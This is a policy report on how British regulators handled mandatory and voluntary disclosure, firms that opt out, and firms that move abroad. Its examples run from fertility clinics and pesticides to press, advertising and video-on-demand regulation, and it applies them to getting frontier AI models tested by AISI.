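The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required clinics and embryo researchers to hold a licence from the HFEA, and required records to be kept. Since 1 August 1991, the HFEA has kept data on all the fertility treatments it regulates (*Why uterine transplantation requires us to rethink the role of the pre-conception welfare principle*).

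The first round of licensing revealed some poor practice. Of the 157 centres that applied, the HFEA refused two clinics and two research projects. It gave others provisional licences on condition that they fix less serious faults. It closed one clinic for using fresh sperm from donors it had not tested for HIV, as The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992) reported. The voluntary body might never have seen such a clinic, because its remit was IVF and embryo research, and a clinic can offer donor insemination without doing either.

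The register also made fairer comparisons possible. The 1992 report found that success rates varied very widely between clinics. It also found that about 20% of treatments worked for women aged 25 to 34 but only about 7% for those aged 40 to 44, so a clinic could look good simply by having younger patients. Sir Colin Campbell, the HFEA's chairman, said he would publish a league table only if the data were good enough. Clinics now have to report every treatment and result in a form the HFEA specifies. *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland* and other countries says the British data have consistently shown little variation between clinics, and that patients' characteristics matter more. Weaker clinics may also have improved since 1992, but regulators need complete and uniform data to detect either that improvement or the effect of patients' characteristics.

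### When telling a GP became a crime

Parliament wanted patients to feel safe about having their names on such a register. Section 33(5) of the 1990 Act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for staff at a licensed clinic to disclose information that identified a patient, even if she consented. They could tell the patient, the HFEA and others covered by a licence, with a few further exceptions. The HFEA could therefore learn everything about a woman's treatment while her general practitioner (GP) learned nothing, unless she passed on the details herself.

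The Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay, told the House of Lords in June 1992 that fertility drugs occasionally overstimulate the ovaries, which can be dangerous, and that a doctor who does not know about the drugs may miss the condition or treat it wrongly. Lord Walton gave the example of a patient who collapses in the street. Her clinic could not tell the casualty department what drugs she had taken, even if both were in the same hospital.

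Doctors could not defend themselves properly either. When a patient threatened to sue, the doctor could at first discuss the case with a solicitor without naming her. Once she issued a writ, the solicitor knew her name, so every new fact about the treatment became identifying information, and the doctor would have committed a crime by providing it.

Lord Glenarthur, who sat on a fertility centre's ethics committee, added examples more closely related to medical knowledge. A fertility doctor could not talk to the haematologist of a leukaemia patient who was about to have radiation treatment. Doctors involved in a patient's care could not find out how the treatment had turned out, so they could not interpret their results properly. The law that imposed these restrictions had also created a national register of treatments and results.

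The HFEA noticed the problem within four months of the register opening. In November 1991, Campbell wrote to clinics about it and asked the health minister to have the Act amended. His next letter (Campbell 1992, in *Confidentiality of Patient Information*) names medical emergencies and advice from lawyers as two problems for which the HFEA "could find no solutions". The HFEA could revise its code of practice after consulting on the changes, but it could not create an exception to a criminal offence.

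The amending Act became law on 16 July 1992. With the patient's consent, a clinic could now give information to a named person, or to anyone who needed it for her medical care or for an audit. It could disclose information without consent in an emergency if there was no practical way to ask her, or where legal proceedings or a formal complaint made disclosure necessary. Ministers could add further exceptions by regulation but could not remove any. Mackay gave a good reason for this in Hansard (1992): nobody can take information back once a clinic has released it.

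Mackay admitted to "a degree of disappointment" at not having foreseen the problem, and said the practitioners the government consulted in 1990 had missed it too. He gave examples of what could happen to a patient but named nobody who had been harmed. The restriction was in force for less than a year, and some doctors may have quietly ignored it. In the Commons debate, the Labour MP Harriet Harman expressed concern about practices developing "outside the law" if Parliament left the wording unchanged (Hansard, 1992).

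Medical researchers had to wait much longer for access. The 1992 exceptions covered care and audits, but a researcher who wanted identifiable records still needed each patient's specific consent. As a result, for nearly two decades scientists could not easily link the national register of fertility treatment to patients' later health. When Parliament returned to the subject in 2007, a group of practitioners writing for the Progress Educational Trust called section 33 "ill conceived". Section 25 of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 replaced it with new disclosure rules, and regulations in 2010 allowed researchers to apply for identifying data from the register.

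### Before and after

| | GMAG, 1976 to July 1978 | GMAG, then HSE's committee, from August 1978 | Voluntary Licensing Authority, 1985–91 | HFEA, from 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Proposals sent by agreement | Compulsory notice of proposed work | Licence applications with research proposals | Licence applications and a record of every regulated treatment |
| Inspections | Only under HSE's general powers | HSE visits, with GMAG's guidance as the standard | Visits by members, by agreement | Compulsory, some of them unannounced |
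| Incident reports | No duty specific to genetic work | Not in the 1978 rules; current rules cover serious accidental releases | No legal duty | An incident alert system, developed after errors at a Leeds hospital in 2002 |
| Informal conversation | Advice on safe working | Advice continued, alongside enforcement by HSE | Meetings during visits | Advice to clinics became one of its legal functions |
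| Permission to share | Signed declarations for sensitive proposals from December 1977 | A crime for HSE to disclose without the supplier's consent, until 1992 | Ordinary law of confidence | A crime for clinics to identify patients to most outsiders; relaxed in 1992, rewritten in 2008 |

### Compelled and volunteered information

The gains are clearest for routine facts that a regulator can define in advance, such as where an experiment will take place or how many embryos a doctor transferred. A duty to disclose raises the minimum that everyone reports, because even the most secretive laboratory has to send the same form as the others. It also gives the regulator a reason to ask questions when a report is missing, whereas under a voluntary scheme it might be missing only because nobody had got round to writing it.

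Volunteered information is different because it includes things the regulator did not know to ask about. For example, a scientist might mention that a cabinet has been leaking, or a nurse might mention that two labels were nearly mixed up. Legal reporting duties usually don't cover such near misses. HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?* sets out the current accident rule for genetic work, which covers only a significant unintended release that puts health or the environment at risk. That rule lets people choose whether to report anything less serious, and those who report know that HSE can prosecute.

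Neither case shows that people volunteered less once disclosure became compulsory, but nobody seems to have counted the informal warnings that GMAG or the Voluntary Licensing Authority received, so there is no baseline for comparison. Companies were still notifying HSE voluntarily about releases and industrial production years after it gained powers over laboratory work, which suggests that legal powers in one area need not end voluntary reporting in another. Regulators can also give people a reason to report. According to HFEA's *State of the fertility sector 2021/22*, the regulator has sent clinics a quarterly update on incidents and complaints since 2019/20. A clinic that reports a mistake can therefore see others learning from it.

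There is better evidence that legal caution reduces sharing. Mackay told the Lords that a patient's consent to disclosure did not have to be in writing. Less than six weeks later, Campbell told clinics that the HFEA's code of practice would require written consent. This was sensible advice to people who faced prison for a mistake, but it made sharing harder than Parliament had intended. The exception for legal proceedings also encouraged caution, because a clinician had to judge whether disclosure was "necessary", and in a prosecution the court would make the final decision. Doctors who were unsure could protect themselves by saying nothing, since the amended Act allowed disclosure but did not require it.

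Secrecy offences can still be useful, because a company or patient who trusts the regulator to keep a secret has less reason to hide it. The Takeover Panel's power to demand documents under section 947, for example, comes with a criminal penalty for officials who leak them. Section 33 went wrong because it listed the people who could receive information and left out some who obviously needed it. AISI's findings about a model's weaknesses would be an obvious candidate for similar protection, but a badly drafted offence could stop its staff from warning the National Cyber Security Centre, or a second developer whose model had the same flaw.

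Even a well-drafted disclosure duty works only on people who know about it and intend to comply. *Envisioning grassroots science*, a study of amateurs who do biology outside universities and companies, includes an interview with a British regulator about how HSE keeps track of them. More than 40 years after notification became compulsory, HSE was relying on occasional informal contact and covert "intelligence".

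## How did voluntary schemes deal with firms that stayed outside?

Companies that know the rules and choose not to follow them are a harder problem for a voluntary scheme than people who may not know the rules, such as HSE's amateur biologists. The drug reviewers of the 1960s barely faced this problem, hearing of only five uncleared drugs in their first 18 months, but other British schemes did. Pesticide makers cut off supplies to dealers who sold products that officials had not cleared. The Leveson Inquiry wanted court costs to favour newspapers that joined a recognised regulator. The advertising industry relies on newspapers, broadcasters and poster companies to reject advertisements that break its code.

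The pesticide boycott held until cheap imports made it profitable to defy and European competition law made it legally risky to enforce. Ministers never brought the costs rule for newspapers into force. The advertising industry's method has lasted longest, but it is weak wherever an advertiser can publish without anyone's permission.

### Clearing pesticides by agreement

The Pesticides Safety Precautions Scheme began in 1957, seven years before Dunlop's drug committee, and worked in much the same way. Russell (1992) describes the process in *Participation in the Development of UK Regulatory Policy for Pesticides*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with officials and companies. The maker of a new pesticide sent the government details of its chemistry, its biological effects, how long it persisted and what it broke down into. Expert advisers studied the data, and officials then cleared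 the product for sale and agreed the precautions on its label. A minister told MPs that manufacturers had undertaken not to market a new pesticide until these steps were complete (Hansard, 1964). Their trade associations made notification a condition of membership.

At first, no firm seems to have stayed outside the scheme. It received about 50 notifications a year up to 1960 and 80 in 1961, according to Hansard (1962). The advisers had never refused a product altogether, though some makers had dropped their plans, possibly because the precautions would have put customers off. The minister knew of no new product that had gone on sale without clearance but, as with drugs, officials could count only the cases they heard about.

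Importers were the first outsiders to cause trouble. In the early 1960s, firms outside the trade associations were benefiting from cheap imports, which tempted the associations' own members to do the same. The main manufacturers' association asked for a law because it could discipline only its members, and small outsiders could undo the effect. A government advisory committee recommended compulsory licensing in 1967, and officials drafted a bill. By 1971, however, the committee considered uncleared imports few and unimportant, and the manufacturers were pressing less hard. The government dropped the bill the following year. Conservationists had also grown less worried as farmers used less of the most persistent chemicals, so imports were only part of the reason. Still, the industry's support for a law seems to have risen and fallen with the amount of business it was losing to outsiders.

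### The boycott

When complaints about uncleared imports returned in the mid-1970s, the agriculture ministry suggested that the industry police itself. In 1978 the trade set up BASIS, a register of pesticide distributors. Registered distributors promised to sell only cleared products and not to supply unregistered distributors. From January 1979, members of the British Agrochemicals Association, the manufacturers' body, promised to supply only registered distributors. More than 95% of British pesticide sales went through the association's members, so a distributor who lost registration would have had very little left to sell.

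The boycott also affected firms that had followed the safety rules. A company that had put its products through clearance could still be shut out because it had not joined BASIS or a trade association.

In the summer of 1981, pesticides were cheaper on the Continent than in Britain, and brokers and farmers began importing them. Many were identical to products that officials had already cleared, and some had been made in Britain and exported. Lord Walston, a farmer and a director of a company making sprays, said in Hansard (1984) that he had benefited from the much lower prices in France and Belgium.

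Importers who wanted to obey the rules found it very hard to do so. The ministry already held safety data on the identical British product, but it had promised the original maker not to use them for anyone else's application. An importer had to repeat the tests or pay the maker for permission, and the maker had little reason to help a cheaper rival. An official told Russell that some makers would even deny that an import was their own product and fudge batch numbers so that nobody could prove otherwise. Some imports did raise safety concerns, because they arrived with foreign-language labels or with instructions that differed from the British ones.

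BASIS made 42 visits to look for uncleared stock. In December 1982 it suspended five firms for 90 to 180 days, and the manufacturers' association asked its members not to supply them.

### How competition law broke the boycott

The suspended firms complained to the European authorities that the boycott broke free trade rules. Russell could not establish where the first complaint came from, though one official blamed the National Farmers' Union, whose members stood to gain from cheaper pesticides. In February 1983 the European Commission objected formally under Article 85 of the Treaty of Rome, which prohibited agreements between companies that restricted competition and affected trade between member states. If the association went on policing the industry through BASIS, it risked fines of up to 10% of annual turnover, which could have meant £700 million for a company the size of ICI. Britain's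 Office of Fair Trading had decided that domestic law on restrictive agreements did not apply to BASIS.

The association told its members to stop acting against firms that broke the BASIS rules, and about 50 companies left the register. British manufacturers seem to have kept to the voluntary scheme. BCPC's *The real organic revolution*, an account from a crop protection body, claims that every manufacturer based in Britain sold only cleared products under it.

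The size of the uncleared trade is hard to estimate because ministers described it differently. In 1982 one spoke of "substantial values" of imports, but in February 1983 another, Peggy Fenner, called them "limited in scale" (Hansard, 1983). That April she told MPs that the Commission's objections concerned competition, and that there were no medical or scientific grounds for tougher controls (Hansard, 1983). In May 1984, eight days before the government announced that it would legislate, a minister was still saying that the voluntary scheme had served the nation well.

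By June, Fenner was admitting in Hansard (1984) that the scheme had "not been fully effective" against uncleared imports. Lord Belstead, who introduced the bill in the Lords that November, said those imports and the Commission's criticism had first led ministers to propose a law. He said suppliers had been caught between their agreement with the manufacturers and customers who could get cheaper products from overseas. Russell also found other influences, such as forthcoming European limits on pesticide residues in food and civil servants' growing concern for the environment, but gave most weight to pressure from Brussels and the loss of control over supply.

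The *Food and Environment Protection Act 1985* (1985) provided for prohibitions on importing, selling, supplying, storing or using pesticides, so it no longer mattered whether a seller belonged to an association. John MacGregor, the agriculture minister who presented the bill to the Commons, said the government would for the first time have the powers it needed to exclude unapproved products (Hansard, 1985). He also promised rapid clearance for imports identical to products already approved. This gave honest importers a way into the market and removed some of British makers' protection from cheaper rivals.

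*The Control of Pesticides Regulations 1986* (UK Government, 1986) introduced the detailed rules in stages between October 1986 and January 1988. The first stage came more than three and a half years after the Commission's objection, and for most of that time Britain had neither a working boycott nor a law to replace it.

Competition authorities do not always object when traders act together. MLex's *Garden center agreements to boycott illegal pesticides* reports that the Dutch authority cleared arrangements between garden centres to curb growers' use of illegal pesticides. The garden centres were supporting an existing legal ban, whereas the British distributors had been enforcing a rule that Parliament had never made, against products that were often chemically identical to approved ones. This may help to explain why the results differed.

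### A newspaper group stops paying

In the press, no supplier could cut off a publisher that stayed outside the scheme. From 1991 the Press Complaints Commission handled complaints that newspapers and magazines had broken the editors' code of practice. Publishers funded it through a voluntary levy collected by an industry body, the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF).

Richard Desmond's company Northern & Shell owned the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Star*, their Sunday editions and *OK!* magazine. It paid no levy from January 2008 to February 2009, after a dispute over fees at a separate trade association. The Commission kept ruling on complaints about the Express papers during that time, so the company received the service without paying. When the company again refused to pay, PressBoF excluded it from the system in January 2011. Raeburn's 2011 email circulating the official statements,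 *Northern & Shell*, includes the industry's account of both episodes.

Exclusion was the strongest measure available, and it mainly hurt readers, because the Commission would no longer deal formally with new complaints about Northern & Shell's titles. It could only help people word a complaint and tell them which department at the company to send it to.

Northern & Shell told the Press Complaints Commission that it was leaving for financial reasons (Slattery, 2011, *PCC budget not hit by Northern & Shell*). The amount was small, since the levy it had skipped in 2008 and 2009 came to nearly £200,000 over thirteen and a half months, or less than £180,000 a year. Money may not have been the only reason. *The Daily Express on Quitting the PCC* (iMediaEthics) reports that the *Express* editor, Hugh Whittow, later gave the Leveson Inquiry more than one.

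PressBoF assured the public that a publisher's departure would not hurt the Commission's funding. But the Commission's chairman, Baroness Buscombe, privately warned that it could undermine the Commission's work. In a letter of 20 January, filed with PressBoF's *Minutes of meeting of Directors* (2011), she wrote that a long absence would probably affect how legislators saw the system, just as ministers were planning a new communications law. The departure therefore exposed the other publishers to the threat of regulation, and they could not make the publisher return.

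Northern & Shell kept some standards after it left. Later that month the *Express* corrected a story about people on incapacity benefit, which had cited official figures that did not exist, after the fact-checking charity Full Fact challenged it. Full Fact welcomed the correction in *Express corrects claim on Incapacity Benefit* (2011) but pointed out that no independent adjudicator remained for contentious cases. Without one, a persistent charity may still get a correction, but an ordinary reader has less leverage in a dispute with a national newspaper.

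### Leveson's incentives and section 40

The phone-hacking scandal broke in the summer of 2011, and the government set up the Leveson Inquiry. Sir Brian Leveson's proposals, published in November 2012, left newspapers free to stay outside a regulator. The industry would set up an independent regulator, and a separate recognition body would periodically check whether it met requirements laid down in an Act of Parliament (Craven 2012, *Leveson one last chance for press self regulation*). Leveson said incentives were needed "to encourage all in the industry to sign up" (Leveson 2012, *Lord Justice Leveson's statement on the publication of his report*).

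Most of those incentives concerned the courts. *Recommends an independent regulator underpinned by statute*, a summary by the media barristers' chambers 5RB, lists cheap arbitration, costs consequences for people who chose not to use it, and exemplary damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant. Politicians set up the recognition system by royal charter rather than statute, but put the incentives in the Crime and Courts Act 2013.

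Section 40 of that Act made exceptions to the usual rule in English courts that the loser pays most of the winner's legal costs. If a newspaper had stayed out of an approved regulator that it could have joined, it would normally have had to pay the costs of anyone who sued it for libel, as well as its own, even if it won. If it had joined, it would normally not have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost, because the claimant could have used the regulator's arbitration scheme instead. A judge could depart from either rule if arbitration could not have settled the dispute or if the result would be unjust.

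This was a much heavier penalty than exclusion from the Commission, because a publisher could be right about every story and still face ruinous bills. It also depended on having an approved regulator to join. The first was Impress, a small regulator whose members were mostly local and online publishers, which the Press Recognition Panel, set up under the charter, recognised in October 2016.

### Why the large publishers refused

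Most national newspapers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which the industry launched in 2014 and which did not seek recognition. The Express titles, previously the best-known outsiders, also joined, even though section 40 was not in force. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* handled complaints themselves.

The publishers objected mainly on principle, because they regarded a recognition body created by politicians as a step towards state licensing of the press. The charter's supporters replied that it kept ministers out of individual decisions and could be changed only with a two-thirds majority in both Houses of Parliament. The publishers answered that a future Parliament might find such a majority. For a newspaper that expected to criticise the government, even a remote risk could outweigh a saving on legal fees.

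Local newspapers feared that cheap arbitration would attract claims that nobody would have taken to court. Many publishers also distrusted Impress because most of its money came from a charity linked to Max Mosley, who had sued the *News of the World* for invading his privacy.

Publishers that refused to join faced very little penalty. Section 40 could take effect only when a minister signed an order, and no minister did. The government consulted on it in late 2016, the Conservatives promised to repeal it in their 2017 manifesto, and Parliament did so in the Media Act 2024. The provisions on exemplary damages came into force in 2015, but they did not bring the large publishers into the recognised system.

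The history of section 40 is therefore weak evidence about whether such an incentive would work, because it was never fully applied. Publishers might have joined a regulator after losing money on a few cases they had won. They might instead have paid up and campaigned against the law, and they would have won sympathy easily because the rule would have punished newspapers for accurate reporting. Ministers had strong reasons not to test the incentive, because the firms they penalised could criticise them in print.

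### Advertising's gatekeepers

The Advertising Standards Authority has no members, so an advertiser cannot leave it as Northern & Shell left the press system. It applies its code to an advertisement whether or not the advertiser has agreed to it. A small levy on spending on advertising space funds the Authority, and media agencies and others collect it through separate bodies. The Authority does not know who has paid, and an advertiser that withholds its share is still subject to the rules.

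When the Advertising Standards Authority upholds a complaint, it tells the advertiser to change or withdraw the advertisement. Most do. If one refuses, the Committee of Advertising Practice, the industry body that writes the code, can alert the media trade associations, whose members then decline to carry the advertisement. The Committee can also require a persistent offender to submit future advertisements for checking before they appear. The advertiser's consent hardly matters because it depends on media owners to publish its advertisements. The Takeover Panel's cold-shouldering relies on a similar refusal by City firms.

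Media owners have several reasons to cooperate. Readers who distrust one advertisement may come to distrust the others, and each refusal costs a newspaper only one customer's business. Broadcasters have little choice, because their Ofcom licences require them to follow the Authority's decisions. A television or radio station that kept running a banned advertisement would risk a fine or even the loss of its licence.

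For other advertising, the legal backstop is now Trading Standards, the consumer protection service run largely through local councils, which took over the role from the Office of Fair Trading. In December 2011 the Authority referred the discount website Groupon to the Office of Fair Trading after finding dozens of breaches of the code in less than a year. The Office investigated, and in March 2012 Groupon gave formal undertakings to change its practices. The Authority had ruled against Groupon many times, but it took a body with legal powers to deal with the pattern of breaches.

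The Authority reports that it had 33,903 advertisements changed or withdrawn in 2024. It found most of them through its own monitoring, which uses software to scan very large numbers of online advertisements, and few through public complaints. The figure measures the Authority's activity rather than the rate of compliance, so a rise could mean that the Authority had become better at catching offenders or that there were more of them.

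### Advertisers who need nobody's permission

Since 2011 the Authority's rules have also covered claims companies make on their own websites and social media accounts, which reach customers without going through a publisher. If a firm selling a useless remedy ignores a ruling, the Authority can name it on a public list, ask search engines to remove paid links to the page, or buy search advertisements that warn people about it. These steps may embarrass a company with a reputation to protect, but they have much less effect on one that can quickly change its name and open a new website.

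The clearest measurements are of influencers, who are paid to promote products to their followers. The Authority followed 122 British influencers on Instagram for three weeks in 2020 and found that they had clearly labelled only 35% of their advertising posts. A larger exercise covering 2024 put the figure at 57% for Instagram and TikTok. That is an improvement, but more than two in five posts still lacked a proper label many years after the rule became well known.

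Social media platforms could act as gatekeepers, since they can remove a post or close an account. Several of the largest have agreed to help the Authority with advertisers who will not comply. But platforms handle far more material than a newspaper's advertising department and usually publish it before anyone has looked at it, so they can often take down a misleading post only after followers have seen it.

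### Who could turn away an untested AI model?

A boycott among developers looks the least promising of these methods for AI. Frontier developers mostly compete for the same customers and do not supply each other, so those that cooperate with AISI have little to withhold from one that does not. A joint refusal to deal would also invite the kind of complaint that ended the pesticide boycott. British competition law still prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and a newcomer could argue that the established firms were using safety as an excuse to keep it out.

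The incentives used by voluntary schemes have a closer counterpart in model testing, since AISI already offers developers expert testing that helps them fix weaknesses. Parliament could add a legal advantage, for example by treating a completed test as evidence of reasonable care if someone later sued over harm from the model. The history of Section 40 suggests that such a measure should take effect automatically rather than wait for a minister to bring it into force. Developers would also have to trust the tester, whereas the large publishers never trusted the recognition system.

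Cloud providers seem the closest equivalent to newspapers that refuse advertisements. Many businesses reach frontier models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which could decline to offer a model to British customers until AISI had tested it. But Google develops its own frontier models, while Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. A cloud provider might therefore have to hold back its own flagship product or that of a company it partly owns, and would lose more than a newspaper that turns away one misleading advertisement. Developers could also still sell access directly, as advertisers can use their own websites.

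App stores could control a narrower route to users. Apple and Google decide which apps most people can install on their phones, and they already remove apps that break their rules. But users could still open the same model in a web browser, and companies could still build it into their own software. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download and run, neither app stores nor cloud providers can do much about it, because copies will soon be on machines they don't control.

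Ministers direct government departments, including what they do as buyers. A department could require that a new model be tested by AISI before it bought access, probably without a new Act. This would reach only developers that wanted public contracts and would not stop sales to anyone else, but a large customer's conditions can influence what a company does for all its customers.

In 2011, nine days after excluding Northern & Shell, the press industry's PressBoF wrote to the Central Office of Information, which bought advertising space for the government, to seek its support. The Office replied that it had no regulatory power over newspapers, that the company's move appeared inconsistent with good practice, and that it would be "monitoring this issue closely". The Office's letter, which PressBoF kept with its minutes, did not threaten to place the government's advertisements elsewhere.

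## How did legally backed schemes deal with firms that opted out or moved abroad?

Northern & Shell could leave the press scheme in 2011 because no law required it to belong. In two other industries, Parliament made it harder for companies to avoid regulation by refusing to join. The law on video-on-demand services, such as catch-up television, defined which companies it covered and left it to a regulator to pursue those that had not come forward. Some adult services then moved control abroad, so the definition no longer covered them. A drug company may decline the government's voluntary agreement on medicine prices, but a statutory scheme then applies automatically. Under either scheme, the company pays a levy on the branded medicines it sells to the National Health Service (NHS).

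### Television on demand

A European directive required minimum standards for on-demand services that resembled television. Britain put them into law in December 2009 and allowed Ofcom to delegate the regulation of these services. In March 2010 Ofcom chose the industry's existing self-regulatory body, soon renamed the Authority for Television On Demand (ATVOD). Of the few rules on content, the most important in practice required services to keep under-18s from accessing material that might seriously harm them, such as hardcore pornography.

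Under the *Communications Act 2003*, as it stood in October 2013, a company had to notify the regulator before it launched a service, pay a fee and answer demands for information. A company that broke these rules risked a fine of up to £250,000 or 5% of the service's revenue, whichever was greater. If fines and orders failed, the regulator could suspend the service, and anyone who kept it running committed a crime. Ofcom reserved fines and suspensions for itself and heard appeals against ATVOD's rulings on which services the law covered.

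The law covered a service only if its main purpose was to offer programmes comparable to television and the person with "editorial responsibility" was under British jurisdiction. Editorial responsibility meant general control over which programmes the service offered and how it organised them. A website could therefore have a large British audience and still fall outside the law.

### Disputes over fees and coverage

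ATVOD began by charging a flat fee of £2,900 per service. Small companies and companies that ran several services objected. Ofcom's (2012) review of ATVOD's first two years records ATVOD's view that these disputes had a "negative and significant" effect on its relationship with the industry. In the second year ATVOD based the fees on revenue and gave concessions to companies earning £100,000 or less. Ofcom thought this had settled much of the argument.

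Disputes over coverage lasted longer. ATVOD had treated video on newspaper websites as on-demand television until the *Sun* appealed and won, after which ATVOD withdrew its rulings against other newspapers and magazines. In the first seven appeal decisions it published, Ofcom left ATVOD's original ruling intact only once. It decided two appeals against ATVOD and sent one case back for a new ruling. In the other three, it rejected the appeal but replaced ATVOD's decision with its own to correct flaws. These were the hard cases, since the great majority of companies that notified a service never appealed.

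Deciding which services the law covered was also slow. In May 2011 ATVOD ruled that it covered two YouTube channels run by BBC Worldwide, for *Top Gear* and BBC Food. Ofcom overturned both rulings on appeal 20 months later (*Ofcom overturns ATVOD judgements*, Advanced Television, 2013). In July 2012 ATVOD had 229 undecided cases about coverage and was closing 10 to 12 a month. At that rate, clearing them would have taken around 20 months, even with no new cases.

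The telecoms company BT suggested that ATVOD and Ofcom discuss difficult cases informally before ATVOD ruled on them. Ofcom refused because it might later have to hear the appeals. If AISI tested models and another regulator heard appeals against AISI's decisions, the two would probably also have to avoid discussing cases before AISI ruled on them.

### Playboy moves to Montreal

Playboy TV UK/Benelux, which ran the websites Playboy TV and Demand Adult, first argued that the sites were nothing like television because no station would show anything so explicit. Ofcom rejected this argument, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In June 2012 the company told ATVOD that editorial responsibility for both sites was moving to Montreal.

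ATVOD ruled in September that the British company was still the provider. Reed Smith (2013), another law firm, lists ATVOD's evidence. The sites still gave the British company's contact details, their terms and conditions were under English law, and their design had not changed. The domain names appeared to be registered in America rather than Canada. An internal email suggested that the person with editorial responsibility was still in Britain.

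On appeal, Ofcom looked at who was doing the work. Playboy had made some of its British staff redundant and transferred their responsibilities to Playboy Plus Entertainment, another company in the group. The product manager, the most senior person running the sites, was in Montreal. In September 2013 Ofcom ruled that control had genuinely moved and that the British company had stopped being the provider before ATVOD's decision (Advanced Television, *Ofcom upholds Playboy ATVOD appeal*, 2013).

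ATVOD complained that Playboy had given Ofcom significant evidence that it had never given ATVOD, and asked to decide the case again. Ofcom refused, saying that Playboy had largely cooperated and that another round would waste time and money. The Act allowed ATVOD to demand information from anyone who appeared to be providing a service, but Reed Smith's account does not mention ATVOD doing so. Either way, ATVOD depended on the company for the facts that determined whether it had any authority over it.

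Ofcom did fine Playboy £100,000 in January 2013, while the appeal was pending, because users could reach hardcore material on the two sites without acceptable age checks (Ofcom's *Playboy fined £100,000 for failing to protect children*). The appeal concerned the earlier ruling on who provided the services, although one trade report, Digital TV Europe's *Playboy TV wins appeal on UK on-demand services* (2013), describes it as an appeal against the fine. The fine seems to have stood, since ATVOD listed it in a presentation that October.

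### How many others left?

In the same presentation, *ATVOD's Year*, Cathy Taylor told other European regulators that operators of adult websites were moving abroad "to evade UK regulations", sometimes to other EU countries. She did not say in her slides how many had moved. An adult service had warned Ofcom in 2012 that ATVOD's strictness might drive legitimate companies offshore, though the service had an obvious interest in looser rules. Playboy's motive is unclear, because Ofcom had to decide only whether the move was real.

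Most of the companies ATVOD caught did not leave. In 2012–13 it found 16 services that let children reach hardcore pornography. Ten changed their systems, three closed, and Ofcom fined the other three (Moynihan, 2013, *Most porn-on-demand services are beyond UK regulation, warns watchdog*). Some of the closures may have been relocations. An earlier offender, Bootybox.TV, "ceased operating in the UK" after ATVOD ruled against it, which could mean that it closed or that it moved abroad.

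Firms that moved abroad were a small part of ATVOD's problem with foreign sites. ATVOD's research found that 200,000 British children under 16 had visited an adult website from a computer in December 2013, and that almost all the sites they visited operated from abroad (Advanced Television's *ATVOD acts against sites in child protection move* (2014)). Even if every British operator had stayed and complied, ATVOD could not have regulated most of what children were seeing.

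ATVOD asked banks and card companies to stop payments to foreign sites that let children in. The payment companies were willing to help design a process, but wanted the law to make clear that the sites were acting illegally. They proposed a licensing scheme like the one Britain was introducing for foreign gambling websites, so that they could refuse payments to unlicensed sites. This would have made them gatekeepers, as newspapers are for advertising, but with a legal rule to rely on.

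### Ofcom takes the work back

Ofcom replaced ATVOD as regulator on 1 January 2016. In its announcement, Ofcom (2015) praised ATVOD's work but said a single regulator would be more efficient and could oversee on-demand programmes alongside broadcasting. Digital TV Europe's *Ofcom to take over VoD regulation from ATVOD* (2015) quotes two further reasons: broadcast and on-demand services were converging, and the EU was reviewing its rules. In *Ofcom to take back video-on-demand regulation from ATVOD* (2015), the lawyer Nick Johnson instead pointed to ATVOD's defeats on appeal.

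Ofcom's efficiency argument for taking over ATVOD's job looks sound. Its *Future regulation of on-demand programme services* (2015) reported that the extra cost was so small that leftover ATVOD fees would likely cover most of it. Ofcom charged the industry nothing for 2016–17. The defeats may also have mattered, but Ofcom did not give them as a reason.

ATVOD had more legal power than AISI has ever had, but the Act allowed Ofcom to revoke ATVOD's role at any time without a vote in Parliament. A statutory footing protects a body from closure only if the statute establishes that particular body, rather than allowing another regulator to appoint it.

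In February 2025 Ofcom absorbed a second co-regulator, the Phone-paid Services Authority, which had regulated services that people pay for through their phone bills, such as charity donations by text and votes in TV talent shows. The Authority wrote the code and Ofcom enforced the Authority's directions. The Authority itself suggested the transfer, according to Ofcom's *The future regulation of phone-paid services* (2024). Its market had once been mostly small companies, a few of which cheated customers. By 2024 larger organisations such as Apple, Google and ITV accounted for more than 80% of revenue, and complaints had fallen significantly.

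Ofcom kept most of the old rules, but some companies worried about losing the informal approach. Infomedia feared that without the Authority's warning letters, investigations would begin before a company could put things right. Ofcom replied that it could still settle problems informally. BT wanted Ofcom to consider more self-regulation in the longer term, but Ofcom thought it was too soon, given the industry's history of harmful practices.

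Two days after the new rules took effect, Ofcom ordered phone networks to report each year what they paid intermediaries in this trade (Osborne Clarke's *Telecoms* (2025)). Networks handle the money and are much easier to find than the small companies behind a dubious text service.

### Following services abroad

Ofcom had to apply the same definition as ATVOD when it took over, so the change did not bring back any service that had left. Bringing them back required new legislation. The Media Act 2024 lets ministers apply stricter rules to video services with more than 500,000 average monthly users in Britain, including services with headquarters elsewhere (CMS's *Media Act 2024*). The government intended the regulations to take effect in April 2026, according to Wiggin's *New Tier 1 VOD regulations bring major streaming services under enhanced oversight* (2026). For these larger services,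 the size of the British audience now matters more than where the provider chooses its programmes.

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to adult websites based overseas, and Ofcom has used it to impose far larger fines than Playboy received. Antoniou (2026) reports a £1.35 million fine in February 2026, the largest at that time for failing to carry out age checks.

Fines on companies based abroad can be hard to collect. Ofcom had earlier fined AVS Group, an adult website company, £1 million. The platform behind its sites used an address in Belize where many companies were registered but had no physical offices. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million* (2025) reports that the BBC asked whether AVS knew about the investigation. The message board 4chan knew Ofcom was investigating it and said it would not comply because it was an American platform. A wider definition makes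 moving abroad less useful to a company with British assets or a reputation to protect, but it has much less effect on a company with neither.

### Two ways to pay for medicines

The drug companies' trade association, the ABPI, negotiates the voluntary pricing scheme with the government and the NHS. The scheme limits how fast the NHS's bill for branded medicines can grow. Between 2019 and 2023 the limit was 2% a year, and companies paid back the excess through a levy (Department of Health and Social Care, *Voluntary scheme for branded medicines pricing and access (VPAS) media fact sheet*, 2023).

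Every member pays the same percentage, even if its own sales have not grown. Suppose the agreed limit allows sales of £10 billion and companies sell £12 billion. The scheme has to recover £2 billion, or one-sixth of total sales, so each company pays back about 16.7% of its own sales. The real calculation is more complicated. Since 2024 it has treated newer and older medicines separately, and the rate for newer ones depends partly on growth forecasts.

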